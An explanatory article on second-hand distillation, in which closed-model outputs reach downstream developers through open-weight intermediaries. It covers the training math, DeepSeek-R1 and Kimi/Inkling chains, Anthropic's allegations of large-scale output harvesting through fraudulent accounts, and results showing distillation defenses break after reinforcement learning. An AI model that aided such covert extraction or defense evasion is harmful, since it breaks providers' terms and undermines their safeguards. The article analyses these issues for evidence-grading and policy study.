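# Second-hand distillation through open-weight models

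## What second-hand distillation is

Second-hand distillation passes a closed AI model's abilities, through an open-weight model, to developers who never used the closed model. Typically, one company runs a language model on its own computers and sells its answers over the internet. Another company collects many of those answers, trains its own model to give similar ones, and publishes that model for anyone to download. A developer, perhaps a start-up that wants a coding assistant, then trains its own model from the published one. This developer has no account with the first company, has not accepted its terms, and may not know that the first company's model was involved.

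Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The first company's model is closed: outsiders can query it but cannot download its weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model does. The developer of an open-weight model has published its weights, so anyone can run the model and train it further. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model more exactly as one that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure that may involve several models and extra processing steps, and returns text. It defines an open-weight model as one that comes with its complete weights, a full account of its architecture, its tokenizer (which splits text into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words) and enough code for a user to obtain every probability the model calculates for a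 given input.

An intermediary is an open-weight model that learned from a closed model and that other models then learn from. A hop is one step in the chain, either from a teacher to a student or from published weights to a fine-tuned copy. A downstream developer is anyone who builds on the intermediary without having used the closed model.

Distillation once had a narrower meaning among engineers. In *Lecture 7* of his course on the later stages of model training, Lambert separates the technical meaning, in which the student matches the teacher's full output probabilities, from today's colloquial one, in which a weaker model trains on a stronger model's outputs. People who complain that Chinese models distill from GPT or Claude are using the colloquial meaning. The two methods require very different access to the teacher.

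### Learning from text and learning from probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. Supervised fine-tuning takes a model that can already do this and trains it further on example answers, which it learns to reproduce. If a teacher wrote the examples, the student receives a question s and the teacher's answer, a string of tokens u₁, u₂, … uₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights so as to shrink the following sum, in which p is the probability the student gives to a token:

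loss = − log p(u₁ | s) − log p(u₂ | s, u₁) − … − log p(uₙ | s, u₁ … uₙ₋₁)

Each term measures how low a probability the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. If that probability is 0.25, the term is 1.39. When training raises the probability to 0.5, the term falls to 0.69. The procedure needs only text from the teacher.

Matching the teacher's full probabilities requires more than its sampled text. If the teacher gives token k probability q(k) at some position, the student's loss there is −Σ q(k) log p(k), summed over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the teacher gives "about" a probability of 0.6, "roughly" 0.3 and everything else 0.1, and the sampled word is "about". A student trained on these probabilities learns that "roughly" was also plausible, which it can't learn from the sampled word alone. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) shows that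 when only the text is available, the teacher's distribution is replaced by a 1 on the sampled token and a 0 on all the others, and the loss becomes that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Both methods move the student toward the teacher's distribution. Lambert splits the loss into the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot change, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Lowering the loss therefore always brings the student closer to the teacher. But sampled text gives only one draw from the teacher's distribution at each position, so a student that learns from text needs more of it to get equally close.

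Closed services rarely return more than text. OpenAI's programming interface has an option that returns probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. In the developer-forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that reasoning models do not support even this. Providers also withhold most of the reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body of companies that build the largest models, describes this as the usual practice. Lambert points out that matching probabilities token by token also requires teacher and student to share a tokenizer, so the method is used mainly within one laboratory's own family of models. Outsiders who distill a closed model therefore nearly always fine-tune on its text.

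A developer who distills from an open-weight intermediary avoids most of these limits. The developer can read every probability and the full reasoning trace, and according to Lambert, distillers turned to open models more often once closed services stopped returning traces. The developer can also have the student write its own attempts while the teacher grades each token. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) finds this technique in most of the year's leading training recipes. The second hop can thus have better access to its teacher than the first hop had. But that access is only to the intermediary's probabilities and reasoning, and anything that was unavailable from the closed model during the first hop is still missing.

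### Two forms of the second hop

A downstream developer can learn from an intermediary either by training a separate model on its outputs or by continuing to train the intermediary's own weights.

Training on outputs requires a set of questions, a way to run the intermediary or rent access to it, and another model to serve as the student. The developer chooses the student's size and design. The student learns what the sampled answers show, such as a way of working through mathematics or a habit of checking results, but little about subjects the questions didn't cover. Everything else in it comes from its own earlier training. For example, *The distillation panic*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned in large part from the outputs of Chinese open-weight models. Outsiders can see this because Nvidia, unusually, publishes the datasets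 it uses for this stage of training.

To fine-tune the weights, a developer needs the download, a licence that permits it, some training data of its own, and hardware large enough to train a model of the intermediary's size, which can run to hundreds of billions of parameters. The developer does not need to query the intermediary. The copy starts with everything in the original's parameters, including whatever the original learned from a closed model in fields the downstream developer never thought about, and keeps all of it except what further training overwrites. Hugging Face describes such losses in its account of developers who distill from an earlier version of their own model to restore behaviour that fine-tuning had erased. Lambert notes that the coding company Cursor built Composer 2.5 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. Composer is a clear case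 of a hop by weights, but it belongs to a second-hand chain only if Kimi K2.5 had itself learned from a closed model, which Composer's own history cannot establish.

The two forms often occur together. A student trained on an intermediary's outputs usually starts as another developer's open-weight model, so it descends from one model through its weights and another through its training text, and each may have its own licence. Fine-tuning that student adds another hop through weights.

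Some chains fit the definition only formally. Interconnects describes a developer who uses a GPT model to produce training data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text, runs the tool over a large stock of documents, and trains a new language model from scratch on the result. The essay leaves open whether that final model counts as distilled from GPT. Each step trained on the outputs of the previous one, but most of what the last model learned came from the people who wrote the documents. GPT contributed mainly a skill at reading page layouts. Such a chain is therefore little evidence of whether a closed model's abilities have spread, and counting hops would not distinguish it from a chain that did spread them.

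### History: from Alpaca to DeepSeek-R1

The practice became widely known in March 2023, when a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, an instruction-following model (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The group started from 175 pairs of instructions and answers written by people. They prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a closed model, to write more in the same style, which produced 52,000 instructions with answers for less than $500. Then they fine-tuned the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, on these examples. That took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

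In a blind comparison, five of Alpaca's authors preferred its answers in 90 cases and text-davinci-003's in 89. They called the test limited in scale and diversity, and it covered requests such as emails and social media posts, for which a short, fluent answer is often good enough. They also found that Alpaca invented facts more readily than its teacher. The result is good evidence that a student can cheaply acquire a teacher's manner of answering, but only weak evidence about harder abilities.

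Taori and colleagues allowed only academic use of Alpaca, and their reasons anticipate much of the later dispute. They cited LLaMA's non-commercial licence, which covered the weights, and OpenAI's terms of use, which applied to the training text and forbade building competing models. They also said the model lacked adequate safety measures. They still published the training data, so anyone could train a model on 52,000 of OpenAI's answers without an OpenAI account.

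On January 20, 2025, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that writes long reasoning traces before it answers, along with six smaller models that had learned from R1 (DeepSeek, 2025). According to *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the laboratory trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for good results, but used only supervised fine-tuning for the smaller models. To make their training data, DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 attempt each problem several times and kept only the correct attempts, which gave about 600,000 worked solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other general tasks, partly from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. Mathematics and code made up three-quarters of the whole set. The examples averaged about 5,400 tokens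 each, for a total of about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with roughly 10 million for Alpaca by Lambert's estimate.

The students were six existing open-weight models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek distilled from text, which Hugging Face calls distilling from "hard labels", although it owned the teacher and could have read its probabilities. The scores below were reported by DeepSeek and show the percentage of problems solved in a single attempt. AIME is an American school mathematics competition, MATH-500 a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond a set of doctoral-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench a programming test.

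| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| R1 (the teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
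| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 |

The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat GPT-4o at competition mathematics but did clearly worse on science questions and programming. Guo and colleagues also trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps, and it scored 47.0 percent on AIME. The same base model scored 72.6 percent when it was trained on R1's solutions instead. Those solutions evidently contained something that a model of that size does not readily find by trial and error.

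DeepSeek published R1 under the MIT licence, a permissive licence that allows almost any reuse on light conditions. Its announcement invited readers to "Distill & commercialize freely" and said they could train on the model's outputs as well as its weights. The Frontier Model Forum counts distillation under an open model's permissive licence as "authorized", and reserves "adversarial" for cases that often involve covert access or a breach of the developer's terms. A downstream developer who trains on a permissively licensed intermediary therefore counts as authorized, even if the intermediary's maker used adversarial distillation to build it.

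R1 is an intermediary only if it learned from a closed model. Guo and colleagues write that they trained its base model on ordinary web pages and e-books. They add that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly, but they deny adding such material on purpose in the final phase of that training. They report that they distilled R1 into the Qwen and Llama students themselves. They acknowledge only that the earlier step, from a closed model to R1, may have happened by accident, and any stronger claim needs separate evidence.

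### What a judge of such a chain has to settle

The factual questions come before the legal ones. Did each hop take place, and is the evidence an admission, a measurement or a rival's accusation? How much of the closed model's ability came through each hop, and how much did the student's makers add themselves? Did the teacher's safeguards carry over, and did any unintended traits? If developers don't disclose a model's origins, a lineage test (a statistical test of whether one model derives from another or trained on its outputs) may still point to an ancestor, and a judge has to know how far to trust it. Provenance, the record of which models and data a model was made from, often has gaps, and how they arose bears on what a downstream developer could have known.

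Second-hand distillation also raises legal questions. Which contracts and licences did each party accept, and do any of them bind someone who accepted none? Does copyright or trade-secret law give the closed model's owner a claim over its outputs, or over a model trained on them? If the intermediary comes from abroad, do national rules restrict its use? The answers determine where along the chain a restriction can still take effect, and whether anything binds the last user.

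## Drawing the chain and grading the evidence for each link

Anyone judging a chain should first write it down, one hop per line, with the exact model version at each end of the hop. "Claude to Kimi to Inkling" is too vague, because Anthropic has released many versions of Claude and Moonshot many versions of Kimi, and evidence about one pair of versions may not apply to another. Each line should also state whether the hop used outputs or weights, when the developer collected the outputs and released the student, and who vouches for the hop.

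A hop through outputs has two parts: a developer collects a teacher's answers, then trains a student on them. The teacher's owner can see the collecting in its own records but normally cannot see inside another company's training. The student's developer knows about both. Everyone else has to work from published documents, release dates and the behaviour of the finished models. The evidence for a hop can therefore have one of three grades:

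- admitted, if the student's developer states that it trained the student on the teacher's outputs;
- alleged, if the teacher's owner makes that charge and states its evidence;
- inferred, if the case rests only on timing and on resemblance between the two models.

An admission is usually the best evidence, because the developer knows its own training data and gains little by inventing a teacher. A developer's silence is much weaker evidence, since a developer that broke a provider's terms has good reason to keep quiet. An allegation from the teacher's owner relies on records that nobody else can check, and the owner often competes with the company it accuses. Collecting the teacher's outputs and training on them may also deserve separate grades, because an owner can have excellent evidence that a company collected outputs but none that it trained on them.

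A chain is no better supported than its weakest hop. If someone thinks the first hop is 50 percent likely and the second 99 percent, they can't consistently think the whole chain is more than 50 percent likely, no matter how open the last developer has been about the second hop.

### An admitted hop: Kimi K2.5 to Inkling

On July 15, 2026, the American company Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, with open weights. Its announcement says the company trained Inkling from scratch on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Post-training, which teaches a model that only continues text to follow instructions and complete tasks, began with supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data "generated by open-weights models including Kimi K2.5". According to the company, this step took a small fraction of the computing effort, and most went into reinforcement learning, with more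 than 30 million attempts at tasks.

This is an admission that names the student, one teacher and the stage of training. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) also mentions the Kimi data and places it in the "final training phase". That is accurate if the phase means all of post-training, although the Kimi data came at the start of it. The article repeats the company's disclosure, so it is not a second, independent source.

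The word "including" in the admission means that the company used other open-weight teachers too, which it does not name. Nor does it give the number of examples, their subjects, or the share that came from K2.5. Fine-tuning on ready-made answers takes little compute, so the small fraction of compute used at that stage doesn't show how much Inkling learned from it.

Someone who checked only the model card, the standard description published with a model, would have missed the hop. Inkling's card on Hugging Face lists public sources, data from third parties, and data "synthetically generated or augmented", but does not name a teacher. A search for admissions therefore also has to cover announcements and technical reports.

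Developers can add another link to the chain by fine-tuning Inkling or by training a model on synthetic data from its smaller version, Inkling-Small. Inkling has an Apache 2.0 licence, as the programmer and blogger Willison points out, and Thinking Machines sells a service for fine-tuning it. The company also recommends Inkling-Small for generating synthetic data for other models.

### The hop from Claude to Kimi K2.5

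The evidence for the earlier hop begins with Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on February 23, 2026. Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of making more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Anthropic says Moonshot used hundreds of accounts to target Claude's abilities in multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and computer use, and later tried to recover Claude's reasoning traces.

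Anthropic also said it had identified Moonshot by matching data attached to the requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This evidence is specific and supports the charge that Moonshot collected Claude's outputs, but outsiders can't test the match because Anthropic did not publish the data. Anthropic also gave no dates for Moonshot's exchanges and did not name any version of Kimi that learned from them. By contrast, it compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with that company's public product plans, and said it had caught the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training.

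Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, so the model could have been trained on exchanges from 2025 but not on any from February. Without dates, nobody outside the two companies can tell how many of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot came early enough. The total was large enough to matter if Moonshot used the exchanges in time, since DeepSeek trained R1's six student models on about 800,000 examples, less than a quarter of that number.

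*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the student model's technical report, does not list Claude Opus 4.5 as a teacher. Moonshot's Kimi Team writes that the candidate answers for supervised fine-tuning came from two earlier Kimi models, K2 and K2 Thinking, and a set of in-house expert models. The team combined these answers with human annotation and several stages of checking. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the report as a competitor whose scores the team compares with its own model's.

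This account deserves some weight, but it is not a denial, and a company that had broken Anthropic's terms would be unlikely to say so. Even if the account is accurate, K2, K2 Thinking or the expert models might themselves have learned from Claude. Before fine-tuning, the team also ran a stage it calls mid-training. The listed data for that stage include long reasoning examples, but the team does not identify who or what wrote them in its description of the stage.

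The resemblance between K2.5 and Claude adds little evidence of distillation. The abilities that Anthropic says Moonshot sought are much the same as those the Kimi Team emphasises in K2.5, which works with images, uses tools and operates a computer. But several laboratories were pursuing these abilities at once, and the Kimi Team cites GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro alongside Claude as examples of recent progress. K2.5's scores also differ from those of Claude Opus 4.5. By the team's figures, K2.5 scores higher on BrowseComp, which tests finding obscure facts on the web (60.6 percent to 37.0), and lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line (50.8 to 59.3). These differences don't rule out distillation, because reinforcement learning can make a student model better than its teacher at particular tasks.

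Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) attributes over 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, far more than its earlier report did. These exchanges took place between May and July 2026, months after K2.5's release, so they cannot have gone into K2.5 and don't belong in the Inkling chain. The second report also alleges that Moonshot trained its models on what it collected, which makes a similar use of the earlier harvest more plausible, but the report still does not name K2.5.

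None of these sources shows that Claude's outputs went into K2.5. The allegation that Moonshot collected Claude outputs comes with stated evidence, but their use in K2.5 is an inference. The chain from Claude to Inkling therefore has an inferred hop followed by an admitted one. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes the same chain in general terms, from Western closed models through "alleged unauthorized foreign extraction" to Chinese open weights and then to Western post-training, with Inkling as the example of the last step. The essay rightly keeps the word "alleged", but it has no evidence of its own for K2.5. The first hop is just as uncertain for Cursor's Composer.

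### Kimi K3 and the argument from timing

Timing can also be evidence against a hop, as with Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had built K3 with the help of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

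Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, answered the accusation on social media. He argued that Fable came out on July 1 and K3 on July 15, so Moonshot would have had to do its research, distillation, training and release in 15 days, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* from Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. China's government also rejected it and insisted that the country's AI industry had made its progress independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

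Xia's argument is strong against the idea that Moonshot built K3 around Fable from the beginning, but weaker against a late round of fine-tuning. Anthropic later reported that Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day. At that rate, Moonshot could have collected in less than four days as many examples as DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. The argument also doesn't apply to earlier versions of Claude.

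*AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers quickly objected that there was no evidence for Kratsios's claim, and that some pointed to technical innovations in K3. Anthropic's September report, published two months after the claim, could have supported it but does not mention K3. It says most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Claude Opus, a different line of models from Fable. The only laboratory it describes as trying to distill Fable is Zhipu, which it says gave up. Kratsios may have seen intelligence that he cannot publish, but until someone publishes it, the link from Fable to K3 deserves no better grade than an inference.

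### A more specific allegation: Claude Opus to Qwen

Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba goes further than its accusation against Moonshot because it names both the source models and the models trained on their output. In the September report, Anthropic says that operators affiliated with Alibaba collected reasoning from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, converted it into supervised fine-tuning data, and used it to distill Claude's abilities into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic counted over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 and called this the largest such campaign it had measured. Traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts.

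Here Anthropic alleges that Alibaba trained Qwen models on the data as well as collecting it. The evidence it describes mainly concerns the collection: the accounts, the volume, and a fixed instruction that appeared in the requests. Anthropic does not explain how it knows which Qwen versions were trained on the data. It does say that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training infrastructure and study model designs. Anthropic might be able to tell from such requests what Alibaba was training, but it is unclear whether it identified the Qwen versions this way.

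*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how people use open language models, dates the release of Qwen 3.5 to February 2026, so exchanges from May to July cannot have gone into it. Anthropic may have in mind earlier exchanges that fall outside its count, or later models in the 3.5 series. As it stands, the figure of 151 million cannot be used as the amount of Claude output behind Qwen 3.5. The same check applies to 3.6 and 3.7, because only what Alibaba collected before it finished training a version can have influenced that version.

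A Reuters story carried by Euronext gives a smaller number for the same company, more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. Reuters had obtained a letter that Anthropic wrote on June 10 to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. The letter already described this as the largest known attack of its kind on Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026).

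The two figures can both be right because they cover different periods. The letter covers 45 days, at an average of about 0.64 million exchanges a day, and the September report covers 92 days, at about 1.64 million. If both are right, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the 56 days after June 5. That is roughly 2.2 million a day, which is below the reported peak but would mean traffic grew a great deal after the period covered by the letter. Anthropic might also have traced more accounts to Alibaba by September, but it does not discuss the difference. Because the two periods overlap in May and early June, adding the figures together would count some exchanges twice.

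Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked for comment on the June letter. It has denied a separate allegation about the supply of computer chips, but that denial is not a response about distillation.

Anthropic has published the following counts for individual laboratories since February:

| Disclosure | Laboratory | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 |
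| February 2026 | Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million |
| February 2026 | MiniMax | not given | over 13 million |
| June 2026 (letter) | Alibaba | April 22 to June 5 | over 28.8 million |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| September 2026 | Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| September 2026 | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| September 2026 | Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
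| September 2026 | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals make a poor ranking because they cover periods of very different lengths. Moonshot's September total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American technology-policy group SCSP, uses the February and June figures and labels them allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified. It also says that its diagram of how abilities travel from closed models to downstream users shows a general mechanism and does not trace the history of every model.

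Exchanges also don't correspond one-to-one with training examples. Anthropic says that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up outputs it already had, and that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers as well as write them. Conversely, a laboratory that buys logs of other people's conversations with Claude trains on outputs that Anthropic may never have counted among that laboratory's exchanges.

### Evidence from Chinese documents

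All the counts above come from Anthropic, which has a stake in the dispute. It competes with the laboratories it accuses, and it used its February announcement to argue for export controls on advanced chips. A different kind of evidence comes from Reuters, whose reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. AsiaOne published their findings on November 17 in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

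Some of these documents are admissions in the strict sense, because the people who trained the student model wrote them. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's closed model o1. They translated the answers with GPT-4o mini, assembled 10,750 examples in two languages, and used them to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In April 2025, an Alibaba research team described a project in which two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote examples in non-Chinese languages. The team improved and graded these examples, then trained smaller Qwen models on them. In February 2026, a group from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan wrote that GPT-4o had produced plans for coordinating several AI agents on programming problems, and that these plans helped train a smaller model to do the same. None of the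 three institutions answered Reuters' requests for comment.

These three papers show that Chinese researchers, including some at Alibaba, have trained open-weight models on the outputs of American closed models and have said so openly. Two of the papers appeared before Anthropic made any of its accusations. The papers are therefore good evidence, independent of Anthropic's records, that hops of this kind occur.

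The three papers do not confirm Anthropic's particular claims. The teacher models in all three are OpenAI's, and none of the papers concerns Kimi K2.5 or the Qwen versions that Anthropic named. An Alibaba research paper doesn't show that its training data went into a Qwen model the company released. In the 2024 project, the student was the university's modified copy of Qwen2.5-72B. Anyone who builds on that copy has o1 in the chain, but the project doesn't affect people who download the original from Alibaba. The review also cannot show how common the practice is, because its documents came from a search for relevant ones, not a random sample.

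Reuters found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones. A US official said Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. At a meeting with American counterparts in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

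### How widely developers build on open-weight models

The more people build on the intermediaries, the more people these grades matter to. Lambert and Brand found that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations of open models rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44 percent in August 2024 and then fell to 11 percent. The 69 percent figure for Qwen, which Sequoia Capital quotes, is the one most often repeated.

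Lambert and Brand obtained these shares from Hugging Face, the main site for publishing open models, where developers can tag an upload with the name of the model it started from. They counted uploads that were tagged with one of about 1,500 language models on their list and had been downloaded more than five times. They left out copies that had only been converted to run on a home computer. The 69 percent is a share of the public, tagged uploads from February alone, so it does not cover models that companies fine-tune and keep private. Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 that same month, and Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 to March 2026 as 40 percent or more.

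The absolute number of Qwen derivatives varies by source. According to Fortune (2026), Alibaba said in August 2026 that there were more than 300,000. Hugging Face counted 151,448 on its own site, with about 180 to 210 new ones a day, in a report from the same month quoted by Constellation Research. Alibaba may include other sites or use a looser definition. The Hugging Face figure is safer to cite because the site holds the records.

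Neither figure is a count of Claude's descendants, because Anthropic's allegation concerns Qwen 3.5 to 3.7, while the derivatives include years of work on older versions. Developers particularly like small, older models. In February 2026, six small Qwen 3 models that Alibaba had released in April 2025 had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all the models of six competing organisations combined. Placing a derivative in a chain from Claude requires knowing which Qwen version it started from and grading the evidence for that version.

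Far fewer developers use Kimi as a base. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, written at the start of 2026, calls the adoption of Kimi and other recent entrants "quite limited". But the tags record only which weights a developer started from. Thinking Machines used text from Kimi K2.5 but not its weights, so a count of Kimi's derivatives would leave Inkling out.

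## Estimating how much capability each hop passes on

Even good evidence that a hop took place leaves open how much ability came through it. A developer can train on a million of a teacher's answers and gain little if its model could already do most of what the answers show. Estimating the gain takes three scores on the same test: the teacher's score t, the student's score b before it trained on the teacher's outputs, and the student's score s afterwards. The recovery fraction r is the share of the gap between student and teacher that the training closed:

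s = b + r(t − b), which rearranges to r = (s − b) / (t − b)

An r of 0 means that the student gained nothing, and an r of 1 means that it caught up with its teacher.

In a hypothetical chain where r is 0.6 at each hop, the closed model scores 90 and the intermediary scores 40 before training. Training on the closed model's outputs raises the intermediary's score to 40 + 0.6 × 50 = 70. A downstream developer then trains another model, which also starts at 40, on the intermediary's outputs. The gap is now only 30 points, so this second student ends at 40 + 0.6 × 30 = 58. It has gained 18 points of the original 50-point gap, or 36 percent (0.6 × 0.6). A third hop of the same kind would leave about 22 percent.

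Real students rarely start at the same level, so their final scores can mislead. If the second student had started at 65, it would have ended at 68, ten points higher than the student in the example, but only 3 points would have come through the chain instead of 18. If it had started at 75, above the intermediary, the formula would predict a fall to 72. A downstream model's strong performance is therefore poor evidence that it gained much capability from the closed model.

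Developers often publish s and t but not b. Those two scores are still enough to set an upper limit on r. As long as the student scores below its teacher, r falls as b rises, so r can't exceed s/t, its value when b is zero. For example, DeepSeek's AIME scores for R1 and its students put r at no more than 0.91 for the 32-billion-parameter student and 0.36 for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. On the easier MATH-500 test, the smallest student's limit is 0.86. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an analysis by the AI research group Epoch AI, cites the same scores as evidence that abilities get harder to pass on as the student shrinks. Its author would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the teacher's full range of abilities.

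### Fine-tuned weights and later reinforcement learning

A developer who fine-tunes the intermediary's published weights avoids the second loss. The copy has the same parameters as the original, so in the example it scores 70 before further training. This makes t − b zero and r undefined. The copy's final score depends on how much of the 70 the new training overwrites and how much it adds. If the developer specialises the copy in legal drafting and it loses 2 points on the original test, it still scores 68, compared with 58 for the student that learned from outputs. The recovery fractions should therefore be multiplied only across hops through outputs.

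Reinforcement learning after distillation breaks the formula for a different reason. It needs no teacher, so the student can surpass the model it was distilled from. If it does, r exceeds 1 and no longer measures how much the student recovered.

Subtracting the later gains does not work either, because they depend on what distillation did first. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that the student sometimes finds. Suppose a student solves a hard problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes 16 attempts during training. The chance that it finds at least one solution to learn from is 1.6 percent. If a few examples from a teacher raise its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 56 percent. The examples raise the student's score on the problem by only about five percentage points, but they make later improvement much more likely.

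Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, found this pattern in small open-weight models. They trained each model on a set of mathematics questions, either by distillation from a larger model (usually one with 14 billion parameters) or by reinforcement learning, and averaged its accuracy over three tests. Reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat both. They tried the combination only on models with up to 3 billion parameters because they lacked the computing power for larger ones. When they let the models attempt each question many times, they found that distillation had done more than reinforcement learning to widen the range of questions a model could eventually answer. Reinforcement learning after distillation then made the model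 more likely to answer those questions at the first attempt.

DeepSeek's comparison on AIME had the opposite result, with its 32-billion-parameter student doing far better after distillation from R1 than after reinforcement learning alone. A likely explanation is that R1 was further ahead of its student. R1 is far larger than that student and writes very long solutions, while the teacher that Javaheri and colleagues used was a modest model that had itself learned by reinforcement learning. Distillation helps more when the teacher can do things that the student would hardly ever do by chance.

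Javaheri and colleagues also found that students with clearly different scores after distillation could have almost the same scores after reinforcement learning. An r measured right after distillation can therefore exaggerate how much the quality of the teacher's text affects the finished model.

### Experiments with a single hop

In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) measured what a small open-weight model can learn from current closed ones. They fine-tuned the student, Meta's 3-billion-parameter Llama-3.2-3B, on reasoning traces from three commercial models and, for comparison, on questions with bare answers. The scores, averaged over three training runs, are the percentages of problems solved on GSM8K, which has school-level word problems, and MATH, which has harder competition problems.

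| What Llama-3.2-3B trained on | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| nothing further | 0.76 | 1.01 |
| questions and answers only | 3.43 | 11.25 |
| traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75 | 12.09 |
| traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57 | 16.33 |
| traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78 | 14.83 |

When a teacher's score is missing, assuming it scored the maximum of 100 gives a lower limit for r. On GSM8K, r was at least 0.51 for Gemini and 0.54 for GPT. It was much lower on MATH, where Claude's student recovered only 17 percent of the gap if Claude solves 90 percent of the problems.

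The starting score of 0.76 percent probably understates what the student could do. A model that has only learned to continue text often fails to give its answer in the form a grading program expects, so some of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning that form. The comparison with bare answers is more informative, but it is also biased, because a model trained on bare answers learns to skip the working, which is a handicap on problems with several steps. The 48 to 51 point advantage of traces over bare answers on GSM8K may largely reflect the benefit of writing out the steps, which any competent teacher can demonstrate. On MATH, training on traces from Gemini scored less than 1 point higher than training on bare answers, and training on traces from Claude scored 5 points higher.

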